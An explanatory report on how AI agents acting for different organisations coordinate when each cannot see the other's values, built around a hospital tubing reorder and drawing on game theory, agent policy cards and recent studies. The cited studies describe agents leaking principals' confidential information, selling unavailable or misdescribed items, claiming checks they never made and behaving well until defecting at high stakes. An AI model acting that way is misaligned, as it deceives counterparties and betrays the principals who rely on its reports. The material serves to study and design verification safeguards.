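# Coordination among AI agents that cannot see each other's values, and what their records reveal about their intentions

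## The problem: two agents, two organisations, and what neither can see

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to reach a goal. It usually consists of a language model and the software that runs it. The model chooses the next step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Organisations first gave agents internal work, such as writing code and sorting support tickets. Some now let them deal with customers and suppliers. When the supplier also uses an agent, two AI systems working for different organisations have to reach an agreement, and neither organisation can examine the other's system. Each organisation must decide whether to rely on an agent whose aims and limits it does not know.

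Companies have not quite reached this point. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in insurance, finance and online retail and found that few of them deliberately connect agents to one another. The nearest live case they name is Pactum, a firm whose agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within fixed limits. People still negotiate for the suppliers, and the report describes putting agents on both sides as a near-term extension of this working system.

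### A joint reorder

Suppose a distributor sells a hospital group infusion sets, the tubing that connects a drug pump to a patient. The group's purchasing agent forecasts use and places orders. The distributor's supply agent allocates stock and books deliveries. To plan a joint reorder, the purchasing agent shares its forecast for the coming month, and the supply agent reserves stock against it. This gives the group fewer shortages and the distributor steadier demand.

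Then the reserved product runs short. The supply agent can ask before it sends another maker's set, or it can send the set and mention the change on the delivery note. Asking first benefits both organisations, because the group can check that the replacement fits its pumps and the distributor keeps the sale without a return. Otherwise, the group may receive a pallet of tubing that its wards cannot use, on the day they need it. The agent still has some incentive not to ask, because asking takes time, the buyer may cancel, and substituting without asking counts as filling the order on schedule.

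A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. Here, the principals are the hospital group and the distributor. An agent's counterpart is the agent on the other side of an interaction, acting for a different principal, so these two agents are each other's counterparts.

### Values, intentions and policies

An agent's values are what its choices actually promote or protect across situations, including ones it has not yet met. An intention is what the agent is trying to bring about by a particular action or plan. A supply agent that ships a substitute may intend to keep a ward running or to clear old stock, and the delivery looks the same in both cases. Both terms are borrowed from how we talk about people, and Reid and colleagues caution that such terms describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like understanding or intent. The definitions here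 do not require either.

A policy is the set of rules under which an agent operates. The escalation policy is the part that determines when the agent must stop and refer a decision, to whom, and what happens while it waits.

Agents can share a policy without sharing values. Imagine two distributors whose supply agents both work under the rule "ask the buyer before sending a different product". The first agent consistently makes choices that protect the use of the product on the ward. The second makes choices that promote completed orders, and it asks because its contract imposes a fine for substituting without asking. In an ordinary shortage both agents ask, so nobody could tell them apart. Now suppose the manufacturer changes the connector on an infusion set but keeps the old catalogue number. The catalogue still treats it as the same product, so the rule does not apply. The first agent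 asks the buyer anyway because the new connector could affect the product's use on the ward, while the second ships the order without asking.

Agents that share values can also fail to coordinate. Suppose the purchasing agent and the supply agent both put uninterrupted supply of usable equipment first. The purchasing agent must refer every change of product to a nurse in charge of equipment and hold the order until she answers. The supply agent must refer a change to a human only when its catalogue lists no equivalent; otherwise it ships at once. On a Friday evening the product runs out, and the supply agent sends the listed equivalent because an empty shelf would be worse. The purchasing agent had expected it to ask first. Nobody's aims were at fault, and the hospital group could not have predicted the substitution from the supply agent's values alone, even if it had known them perfectly.

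Knowing which model the other side uses doesn't help much either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, imagines two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. It is hard to say whether any flight would satisfy both or each would fight for its own destination. The paper predicts that agents unsure of a collaborator's intentions will "hedge and protect", as people do. This is a thought experiment, but in the hospital case, a group that hedged would hold extra stock and keep a second supplier on call, which would reduce the savings the joint reorder was meant to bring.

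### Why one organisation has it easier

If the hospital group owned both agents, most of this would be an engineering problem. The group could write both sets of instructions, read both logs, run the two agents together in a test environment, and shut either one down. It could settle the question of substitution by giving both agents the same rule.

Reid and colleagues give an example of why that control matters. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a line of plain text, without including where the contractor lives or which class to book. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The remedy is a form with a field for each of these facts, which makes the booking agent stop and ask if a field is empty. The company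 can impose the form because both agents belong to it, whereas the hospital group can only propose one to the distributor.

Agents can be hard to understand even for the organisation that owns them. They act faster than reviewers can read, the history of a task is scattered across several agents' logs, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what it then does. Still, the owner has access to all the available evidence and can halt the work while examining it.

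*Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* draws a similar line for computer networks.

That 2026 paper concerns agents that manage separately run parts of the Internet, and contrasts them with robot swarms, whose members typically work towards a collective goal. The Internet agents have independent operators and cooperate without full trust. Each pursues its own objective, which the others may not know or which may conflict with theirs.

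### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis of trust | A case for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | Direct knowledge of its own agents | The purchasing agent sends a request to the group's own stores agent |
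| Federated governance | Several organisations, through an agreement or a platform's terms | The agreement, or a party that mediates | The purchasing agent reorders from the distributor under a standing contract |
| Open environments | No central authority; some participants adopt common standards | Verification where it is possible, otherwise none | The purchasing agent finds an unknown seller online during a shortage |

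An organisation's own deployment choices decide its tier, and it can change tier without noticing. A hospital that built its ordering portal for human sales staff may believe it governs the whole system, but it is wrong once a supplier puts an agent on the other end. Two hospitals in one group with separate budgets could also face a mild form of the same problem, because the report's definition of an organisation includes any unit with its own governing authority.

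The joint reorder belongs in the federated tier. The report gives a nearly identical example, in which a procurement agent negotiates with a supplier's fulfilment agent under a standing agreement. Federated governance has an agreement layer, which contains the principals' contractual commitments, and an infrastructure layer of shared message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Neither layer lets the hospital group command the supply agent. The group can stop its own purchasing agent, but it cannot call back a lorry that the distributor has already loaded. The report calls this cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, undoing it requires cooperation, a dispute process or a court, all of which move at human speed.

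Even with a shared format, two organisations can use the same field name to mean different things. One of the report's examples is "authorised". "Substitute" could easily be another, if the distributor's catalogue treats two makers' infusion sets as a single item.

### Two kinds of opacity

This report uses "cross-organisational opacity" to mean the limits on oversight at the boundary between organisations. The hospital group cannot inspect the supply agent's design, configuration or running state, and neither organisation can see the other's logs or monitoring. When the wrong tubing arrives, the group's log shows an order and a confirmed delivery, the distributor's log shows a substitution, and nothing links the two records. Opacity also weakens testing, because if the group tries its purchasing agent against a stand-in for the supply agent, the result depends on the group's guesses about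 how the distributor built the real one.

Counterparty opacity is a deeper problem, in which an organisation cannot establish a counterpart's incentives, capability and behaviour in advance and no mediating authority vouches for them. Reid and colleagues list it as a risk of open environments, where an agent may not know which principal its counterpart acts for, or even whether the counterpart is an AI agent. They doubt that watching behaviour solves this, because evidence builds up only over repeated dealings and a hostile agent can manipulate it by behaving well until the stakes are high and then defecting. They advise treating every counterpart in an open environment as a possible adversary, however cooperative it first appears.

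The tiers are less separate than this suggests. The hospital group knows from its contract who the distributor is and what it has promised, but not what the supply agent will do when stock runs short and answering a question might lose the sale. The report acknowledges, in its discussion of the federated tier, that a principal may commit to fair dealing but that whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets its instructions when it acts. So a contract removes only part of counterparty opacity. The advice to assume hostility is sensible for an unknown seller, but if the hospital group followed it here, it would lose most of the benefit of dealing with a distributor it has good reason to keep.

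Full inspection is unrealistic because both organisations have confidential data to protect. The distributor also serves rival hospitals, and its agent's instructions may contain those hospitals' prices and the distributor's own margins. The report proposes shared oversight of the agents' interactions instead.

### Playing against an unknown type

Game theory has a standard way to describe decisions of this kind. According to the online economics library Econlib, John Nash had concentrated on games in which each player knows the others' preferences, and John Harsanyi asked what changes when they do not. He answered in 1967 in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*. Each player has a type, which consists of the private facts that determine how it will act, such as its aims, constraints and dispositions. The other players cannot see this type, but they can assign a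 probability to each possible type and choose the action with the best expected result.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose the supply agent either always asks before substituting or never does. The hospital group gains 10 from a joint reorder in a month when nothing goes wrong, loses 190 in a month with a silent substitution, and gains 0 from ordering separately. Shortages occur in one month out of ten. The group therefore expects 10 a month with the type that asks, and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190 = −10 with the type that doesn't. If it assigns probability *p* to the type that asks, its expected result is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, so the joint reorder is better than ordering separately only if *p* is above one half.

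If a silent substitution caused a loss of only 30, the group's expected payoff would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 even if the supply agent were certain to substitute without asking, so the group could coordinate without investigating. The supply agent's type matters to the decision only when the possible loss is large enough.

The distributor also does not know whether the purchasing agent will answer a question within the hour, leave it until Monday, or respond to news of a shortage by moving the order to a competitor. If the last seems likely, asking looks risky. The supply agent's choice may therefore depend on what it expects of the purchasing agent, which depends in turn on what the purchasing agent expects of it. Harsanyi began his paper with the disadvantages of modelling such a chain of expectations directly. In his model, a player's type includes the probabilities it assigns to the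 other players' types, so the analysis does not have to work through each expectation in turn.

Harsanyi's model fits AI agents imperfectly. For most of the paper, he assumes that the players' probabilities are consistent, as if a lottery with known odds had assigned their types. No one has such odds for supply agents. They are new, and an operator can change the model or the instructions overnight, so last year's frequencies can describe an agent that is no longer running. A player in Harsanyi's model also knows its own type, whereas the distributor may not know what its own agent will do. Reid and colleagues call the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it the specification-execution gap. Because of this gap, the distributor can be wrong even when it promises in good faith that its agent will ask.

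The hospital group therefore needs evidence about this particular agent, and there are three proposed sources. A declared policy is a statement by an agent or its operator of what the agent values, what it may and must not do, and what it will refer to a human. An attestation is a statement about an agent, signed by hardware or a third party, that the recipient can check. An audit record is a log that an organisation keeps of what an agent did, and sometimes of its stated reasons, so that others can examine it later.

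## Working out what must be known and who will check it

The hospital group needs to know what the supply agent will do in the few situations where the distributor's interests differ from the group's, not everything the agent values. Where the interests agree, an agent that puts the wards first and one that puts completed orders first do the same thing, so knowing which one it is dealing with would not change the group's decision.

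The group depends on the agent's values only in situations that nobody foresaw, such as the new connector under an old catalogue number. Once the group has thought of such a case, it can ask the distributor what the agent does when a part changes but its number doesn't. It can also limit how much it has at stake in the cases it fails to think of.

### Where the interests part

The two agents' interests can be shared, opposed or mixed, depending on what they are settling. Booking a delivery slot is close to pure coordination, since both sides want the lorry to arrive when the loading bay is free and neither gains by misleading the other. But the supply agent can still be wrong. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes agents that unintentionally overstate what they can do because they misjudge their own abilities. The group should therefore check important claims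 even when the agents' interests align.

Price is the opposite case, because every extra dollar for the distributor comes from the group. The group can therefore assume that the supply agent will push for a higher price, and it protects itself with a maximum price and a rival quote, which work against any type of agent.

A shortage is an intermediate case. Both organisations want the order filled, but asking first may lose the distributor the sale, so the group's result depends on the type of agent it faces.

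Even in bargaining, knowing what the other side wants may help an agent little. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, and by the middle of a negotiation, more than 70 per cent of the preferences that informed buyers attributed to the seller were right. Agents without the list also guessed better than chance, so they form a view of a counterpart unprompted.

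Sellers made poor use of the list. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal), informing only the seller raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. With 100 trials per condition, the seller's drop is within two standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that the list failed to help the seller than that it did harm. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted and get nothing in return, and the opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's preferences did. The main runs used Qwen3-235B, and a replication used DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

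### How sure the group must be

Suppose that over a quarter the joint reorder gains the hospital group $10,000 if the supply agent is of the type that asks first. It loses the group $40,000 if the agent is an opportunist, meaning one that asks only when asking costs it nothing. Ordering separately gains and loses nothing. These totals already allow for how often shortages occur. If *p* is the probability that the agent asks first, the group's expected result from coordinating, in dollars, is

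10,000*p* − 40,000(1 − *p*) = 50,000*p* − 40,000.

This is above zero only if *p* exceeds 0.8. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which here is 40/(10 + 40). The threshold is 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal, as in the earlier example, and 0.95 when the loss is nineteen times the gain.

Suppose the group's experience with other distributors suggests a starting probability of 0.7 that the agent will ask first. Coordinating would still lose the group $5,000 on average. The group can decline and order separately. It can learn more, for instance from records of past shortages, which may change the 0.7 estimate. Or it can change the terms so that an opportunist would cost it less, which lowers the 0.8 probability needed to break even.

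The group should pay to learn more only if the answer could change its decision. If the probability that the agent asks first is 0.7, the group would otherwise decline to coordinate and gain nothing. A check that revealed the agent's type with certainty would let the group coordinate whenever the agent is one that asks first, so the check would be worth up to 0.7 × $10,000 = $7,000. A check that could raise the probability to 0.75 at most would be worth nothing, because the group would decline whatever the result. Certainty is worth most at the threshold of 0.8, where it is worth $8,000. A group that is already 95 per cent sure should coordinate, and certainty would save it only 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000.

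An organisation should not assume that its agent will decline when the figures show that it should. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents acting as consumers dealt with experts who knew more than they did. In some settings they kept approaching the experts even though they earned less on average than they would have by staying out. The hospital group would do better to give its purchasing agent the threshold explicitly, or to have ordinary software apply it.

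### Questions to ask about any counterpart

The calculation needs only a few facts, which the group can collect by asking:

1. In which situations do the two principals' interests part? For the joint reorder these include a shortage, a changed part under an old number, and perhaps stock that is close to its expiry date.
2. What would each type of agent do in those situations? If an opportunist would act just like an agent that asks first, the group can drop the situation from its list.
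3. What does the group gain if the agent is of the better type, and what does it lose if not? The loss is larger if nobody can undo the action.
4. How probable is the better type at present, and what is that estimate based on?
5. What evidence could carry the estimate across the threshold, and what would it cost?
6. Who will obtain that evidence and check it?

The purchasing agent, which is already exchanging messages with the supply agent, can be left to do the checking only if AI agents check what a counterpart tells them even when nobody has instructed them to.

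### Do agents check without being told?

The most direct evidence comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the software company Salesforce. The team recorded more than 2,500 runs in which AI agents worked for different principals. Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, and had private documents, passwords and tools, as well as a written brief from its principal. It could look up other agents in a directory and message them, but it could not open their files. The agents ran on commercial agent software (Claude Code, Codex or Cursor) with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

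The runs covered 488 scenarios in eight families, which the researchers grouped by how far the principals' interests agreed.

| Interests | Families, with number of scenarios | What an agent might hold privately |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Legal work (224), a growing data team (83), customer records (48), risk management (19) | Documents or access that the others need |
| Mixed-motive | Software engineering (46), security incidents (10) | Evidence of a fault, or an instruction to cover it up |
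| Competitive | Commerce (32), contract negotiation (26) | Prices, stock levels and spending limits |

The researchers scored the runs at three layers. The environment layer recorded what happened, such as tool calls and file changes. The outcome layer tested whether the finished product, such as a contract or database entry, was correct. The conduct layer checked each agent's messages for leaked secrets, false claims and disloyalty to its principal. From these records the researchers listed 20 kinds of failure: five in finding and using other agents, five in keeping records consistent, four in verification and six in conduct.

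They found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim, though agents occasionally repeated a calculation. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on web text that other agents had quoted to it. It had not opened any of the pages, though its answer happened to be right.

The agents often did not ask for missing documents. Whether a lead agent did so depended largely on whether the task named who held them. Several lead agents reported papers as "not provided" when a single message to an agent in the directory would have reached someone who had them.

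Noticing a contradiction did not always help either. In one scenario, a shopping agent needed eight tents by a fixed date. The merchant's agent claimed only two were left and the other six would have to wait for a restock 18 days away. The shopper pointed out that a public shipping board showed a carton of the same tents due to leave the warehouse two weeks before the deadline, and it asked for the stock count. The merchant's agent refused to give it, and the shopper gave up and bought none, although the warehouse held 40 tents.

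In an escrow dispute, a marketplace's agent held the $428 payment because the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers. It then accepted the seller's word that the parcel's postcode matched the order. The seller's own filed record showed a different postcode, which would have entitled the buyer to a refund. In a security incident, an analyst's agent told the lead agent that the wrong server had been isolated. The lead refused to correct this, and the analyst's agent then entered the wrong server in the key field of its own report, although its written account named the right one.

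These cases narrow the main finding a little. The shopper compared the merchant's claim with a public board, and the analyst compared the lead's claim with its own evidence, so the agents could doubt a counterpart. They failed to obtain new evidence or to act on the doubt. The separate containers also put many sources out of reach, which may explain part of the result. The hospital group's purchasing agent has the same limitation, because it cannot open the distributor's stock system.

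A correct outcome can hide bad conduct. In one run, a vendor's agent and a client's agent settled a dispute over service failures for $24,000 in credits, and their matching records passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed its principal's confidential finding about the cause of one incident in order to refuse a credit for it. The AI judge of conduct gave it 4 out of 10 for disclosure. Higher scores appear to mean worse breaches, since a seller's agent that gave away its lowest acceptable price in another run scored 9. The hospital group would miss a leak like this if it judged its purchasing agent only by the orders the agent placed.

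Checks did happen when they were built into the rules of the interaction. One sealed-bid auction gave the item to the highest authorised bid, whatever the bidders said. Deceptive buyers' agents lost to honest ones that bid their maximum, and nobody had to detect the deception. In a software scenario, an automatic comparison rejected the first version of a file because its numbers differed from the reference by as much as 13.77. The release went ahead only after later rounds showed no difference. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a system of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol or mechanism does the checking.

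Their method limits how far these findings can be trusted. AI agents did much of the tagging, and although people validated the consequential cases, the researchers accept that they may have missed some failures. The tagging could also have missed an occasional check, so "no agent" is a strong claim to base on it. Each model ran only in agent software that suited it, so nobody can fully separate the model's effect from the software's. The study shows which failures occur but does not estimate how often. About three quarters of its scenarios were cooperative, and in those it is often reasonable to accept a colleague's word.

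### Experiments in which agents do check

In other experiments, agents checked readily, sometimes too much. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put four agents in an escape-room game where each knew the answer to one of four puzzles. An agent could pay a coin to look at another's puzzle and solve it itself. To escape, an agent had to volunteer the full password, and a wrong password eliminated the volunteer. If none did, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script.

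Without memory of earlier games, the six models Chen tested made between about two and six checks a game. When they could remember that the scripted partner had always been right, four of them cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Checking rose again when the partner failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost six times a game however reliable its partner was, and nearly all its eliminations came from indecision, so constant checking was not a safe default. But the partner in this game had no reason to fake reliability. A supply agent that behaved well until a large order came along would benefit from the drop in checking that a good record brings.

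In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they could rely on a partner, test it, help it or do the work another way. The instructions stated every cost and probability, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to skip an available test. Six of the models still bought such tests, 108 in all, and 61 of these could not have improved any later decision even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol bought none, and it chose correctly at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

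*The Troy Moment* (2026) reports that when groups of agents worked on the same code, they typically inspected the relevant source or test before endorsing another agent's diagnosis.

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect when Chu and Huang offered it tests at a stated price, but it was also the model behind the shopper that failed to buy the tents. A plausible explanation is that the two games listed checking among the available moves and the coding agents could open the source themselves, while an agent in the Salesforce-led study had to think of checking and then find a way to do it.

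One of Chu and Huang's comparisons supports this explanation. In seven pairs of closely matched scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 could learn about a partner either by buying an audit or by dividing the work so that the results revealed the partner's performance. It bought the audit all seven times. When it could learn only through the division of work, it chose the option with the lowest immediate cost all seven times and lost the information. This is a small sample from one model, and the experiments differ in many other ways. Still, the result suggests that the hospital group should give its purchasing agent a named check, with a cost and a rule for when to use it, because a general instruction to be careful may produce either no checks or useless ones.

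### Who should do the checking

A check is useful only if it uses evidence that the counterpart does not control. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents bought and sold for their users. Each of five models in turn controlled 20 of the agents for a simulated week. Under ordinary instructions, which included describing items truthfully and listing only items they owned, these agents committed to 916 deals as sellers, and 141 of those deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated.

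In 137 of those 141 deals, the buyer had used the market's inspection tool before confirming. The tool returned only the quality value stored with the listing, so it could not show, for example, that the seller had already promised the item to someone else. A person collecting a camera would notice if it was missing. Wang and colleagues treat these 137 sales as failed in their adjusted count. The hospital group could make the same mistake by checking a delivery against the distributor's own catalogue, where two makers' infusion sets may appear as one item.

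The same experiment gives a reason to ask what targets a supply agent's principal has set. Sales quotas and deadlines raised the number of attempts to promise one item to several buyers from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break a rule. When the researchers instructed the agents to exploit other traders, GPT-5.4's share of deals with unavailable or overstated items rose from 13.9 to 55.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1 to 16.2 per cent. An agent's behaviour therefore depends both on its model and on instructions that the group cannot see.

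A signature alone is not independent evidence. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a format for messages between agents, points out that a signature proves who sent a message, but the sender is the party whose claim is in doubt. The paper's solution is to use evidence recorded by someone other than the agent.

A separate system can also do the checking. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), pairs of agents with different information worked on a shared task. Pairs using GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded 51 per cent of the time without a separate verifier and 80 per cent with one. The agents had a common goal, so this is only weak evidence of how a verifier would perform when a counterpart has a reason to mislead.

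*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes software that sits between two negotiating agents, checks each message against the agreed rules, sends back any that break them and keeps a log. It does this even if neither agent thinks to check. The software can reject an offer that arrives after the deadline, but it cannot verify an agent's claim that a warehouse is empty.

The hospital group can therefore divide the work. Its ordering system can refuse any delivery notice whose product code differs from the order, unless the notice carries the group's approval. This catches every openly recorded substitution, but it misses a connector that was changed without a new product code, so staff at the loading bay have to inspect the goods. The purchasing agent can carry out the specific checks the group has listed. People in the group should set the threshold and decide what counts as evidence,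 since they are responsible for the loss if the estimate is wrong.

None of these checks lets the group predict what the supply agent will do when stock runs short. The group can start by asking the distributor, which may have a written policy on this.

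## Reading a declared policy

The distributor's policy may be a clause in the contract, an answer to the group's questionnaire, or a machine-readable file, usually called a card, that the supply agent publishes about itself. The purchasing agent can read a card without human help and compare it with its own. Three published card formats differ widely in how much of the substitution question the purchasing agent could answer from them.

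### What a card can contain

The best known is the Agent Card, which is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Google developed A2A, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. An Agent Card lists an agent's skills and its endpoints, the network addresses where it takes requests. From the supply agent's card, the purchasing agent could learn that the supply agent can reserve infusion sets and book a delivery, but not what happens when the sets run out.

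In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked A2A and four other protocols for six things agents need to govern themselves as a group: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, human escalation and audit. They counted only what each specification defines, since a developer can send almost anything through a protocol as free text. No protocol scored more than 2 points out of 12. A hospital group buying tubing doesn't need voting or recorded dissent, so the totals exaggerate the problem for its purposes. But it does need human escalation, which all five protocols lack. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, comes closest by allowing a request for human input while a tool is running, but it cannot specify which decisions must go to a person.

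Developers can extend A2A, and at least one vendor has published an add-on to the Agent Card that covers escalation (the Alignment Card, described below). Kang and Diponegoro's report that nobody had proposed or built an extension for governance is therefore slightly too strong.

In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes the Policy Card, a file that travels with a deployed agent and binds it to its operator's rules. Each rule names who acts, the action, what it applies to, a condition, and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. In the paper's banking example, a payments agent may pay up to £2,000 to an existing payee if the risk score is below 0.70 and the other checks pass. A first payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee needs a supervisor's approval, and a match on a sanctions list blocks the payment. An exception to a rule needs a named approver, a justification and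 a time limit. The card also lists what the agent must log and how long the operator keeps the logs.

The distributor could write its substitution rule in this form: if the shipped product's code differs from the code ordered, require escalation. The hospital group might never see the rule, though, because a Policy Card is mainly for the operator and its auditors. Mavračić suggests that operators could encrypt cards so that only authorised agents and overseers can read them.

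Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* attaches an Alignment Card, meant for counterparts, to an A2A Agent Card. The Alignment Card lists the values an agent claims, the values it regards as conflicting with them, the actions it may take alone, the actions it must never take, and when it escalates. It also contains an audit commitment, which covers the format of the agent's log, how many days the operator keeps it, and whether others can query it.

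| | Agent Card | Policy Card | Alignment Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Finding agents and handing over tasks | Binding one deployed agent to its operator's rules | Telling counterparts how an agent will behave |
| Values | None | Possible, written as obligations | A list of value words |
| Permitted and forbidden actions | Skills only | Allow and deny rules | Two lists of actions |
| Referral to a human | None | A "require escalation" effect | Escalation triggers |
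| Logging | None | Events, fields and retention period | Log format, retention period and access |

Mnemom is a small vendor. In March 2026 its GitHub page listed ten software repositories, and the one for this protocol had six stars, which developers use to bookmark projects that interest them. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *@mnemom/agent-alignment-protocol* recorded twelve versions of the JavaScript package in its first month and no stars. Stars don't measure use, but Mnemom's own pages name no outside organisation that relies on the protocol. The hospital group's distributor is therefore unlikely to have an Alignment Card. The format is still worth studying because it includes an automatic test of whether two agents' values are compatible, and any successor would face the same difficulties.

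### The compatibility check, worked through

Before two agents start work, one can run the check on both cards and a description of the task. The check returns a yes or no on compatibility, a score and a list of conflicts. If the answer is no, Mnemom's sample code suggests referring the matter to the principals or negotiating a narrower task.

Mnemom's README does not give a formula for the score, so the figures here use an invented one. The score is the share of the purchasing agent's declared values that also appear on the supply agent's card. The cards are incompatible if either agent declares a value that the other's card lists as conflicting.

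Suppose the purchasing agent declares four values: principal benefit, transparency, continuity of supply and minimal data. Its card lists "data pooling" as conflicting. The supply agent declares the same first three values, but its fourth is data pooling, because the distributor combines its customers' forecasts to plan stock. Three of the four values match, so the score is 0.75, and the check reports one conflict.

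Catching this conflict is useful because the purchasing agent was about to give a month's forecast to a distributor that also serves rival hospitals. A person at the group can now call the distributor, which agrees to use the forecast only for the group's own stock and replaces "data pooling" with "minimal data" on the card it shows the group. The score rises to 1, the conflict disappears, and the agents proceed.

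When the product runs short, the supply agent sends another maker's set and mentions the change on the delivery note. Nothing on the agent's card is false as the distributor reads it. The distributor takes "continuity of supply" to mean that every order line ships on time, but the hospital group takes it to mean that every ward has tubing it can use. The distributor also thinks a line on the delivery note is enough for "transparency", while the group expects a message before the lorry leaves.

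"Principal benefit" is worse, because the two agents have different principals. One agent promises to serve the hospital group and the other promises to serve the distributor. Those aims conflict in a shortage, but the check counts the shared phrase as agreement and raises the score.

The invented rule could just as easily miss a real match. If one card contained "ask first" and the other "buyer consent", the rule would find no match, although both phrases describe what the group wants. A better comparison of meanings might fix that, but it could not show what the distributor means by "continuity of supply" if the card contains only those three words.

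In its README, Mnemom also warns that the check covers only declared values and does not verify that agents hold them or will act on them. It calls AAP "a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol". Even if both organisations used every word in the same sense, a high score would show only that they had published similar cards.

### When a free statement is worth believing

Publishing a card takes almost no effort, and the reader usually cannot check it immediately. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In the standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows a fact that matters to both sides and sends a message about it, which takes no effort and cannot be verified. A receiver then chooses an action. Crawford and Sobel showed that the message can carry some information if the two sides' interests are close enough, but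 less as those interests move apart.

Their best-known example fits the shortage fairly well. Suppose the supply agent knows a substitute's suitability, a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the group considers every value equally likely. The group wants to accept a share *s* of the missing order in substitutes. The distributor earns more on substitutes, so it wants the group to accept *s* + *b*, where *b* measures how far their interests diverge. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share it wanted and the share the group accepts.

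Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the group believed exact figures, an agent that knew *s* to be 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the share it wanted. The group would expect this and stop believing exact figures. It can still believe a coarser message, in which the agent reports only "poor" when *s* is below 0.3 and "good" when it is above. The group then accepts the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". At *s* = 0.3 the agent would like a share of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It does better by reporting "poor" when *s* is lower and "good" when *s* is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

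With *b* = 0.1, at most two distinct messages can be credible. With *b* = 0.05, there can be three. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message is credible, and the group should ignore the agent's report and accept half. If *b* is zero, the agent can report the exact number.

The same reasoning applies to the promise on the distributor's card, "our agent asks before it substitutes", although it is about the agent's type, which has no scale from 0 to 1. A distributor whose agent does ask will make this promise. A distributor that profits from silent substitution also wants the joint reorder, so it will make the promise too if it loses nothing by doing so. The group started with a probability of 0.7 that the agent asks first. Since both kinds of distributor would make the promise, reading it should leave that probability at 0.7, which is below the 0.8 the group needs.

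The statement becomes informative only if some opportunists would not make it. Let *q* be the share of opportunists who would. If every agent that asks first comes with the statement, the group's new probability is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*q*).

This exceeds 0.8 only if *q* is below about 0.58, so the group would need reason to think that more than four in ten opportunists would refuse to make a false promise. Some would refuse, because people who run companies often dislike lying and want next year's business. The group has less reason to count on that if the distributor has one big order in view and few repeat customers.

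A statement that loses the sender business is more credible. For example, the group can believe an admission on the card that the agent ships listed equivalents without asking, because an opportunist would gain nothing by falsely admitting to this. The group can also rely on most statements about delivery slots. It should be most sceptical of reassurance about situations where the distributor would profit by breaking its word.

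Crawford and Sobel assume that the sender knows the truth. Because of the specification-execution gap, the distributor may not know it. Even an honest card can therefore be wrong, and a test for honesty would not reveal the error.

### Turning the card into predictions

Since the value words on a card predict so little, the group should translate them into actions. It already has a list of situations where the two organisations' interests diverge, and it can ask what each entry on the card implies in each one. If an entry fits two very different actions in the same situation, the group can't tell from it which action to expect.

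| Entry on the card | Situation | Two actions that both fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparency" | The ordered set runs short | Message the group before loading, or note the change on the delivery slip |
| "Continuity of supply" | The ordered set would arrive a day late, another maker's set on time | Wait a day, or ship the other set |
| "Escalate if the product code differs" | The shortage begins on a Friday evening | Ask the hospital's equipment nurse, or ask the distributor's own shift manager |
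| "No substitution without consent" | The maker changes the connector but keeps the code | Ask about the new connector, or ship it as the ordered product |

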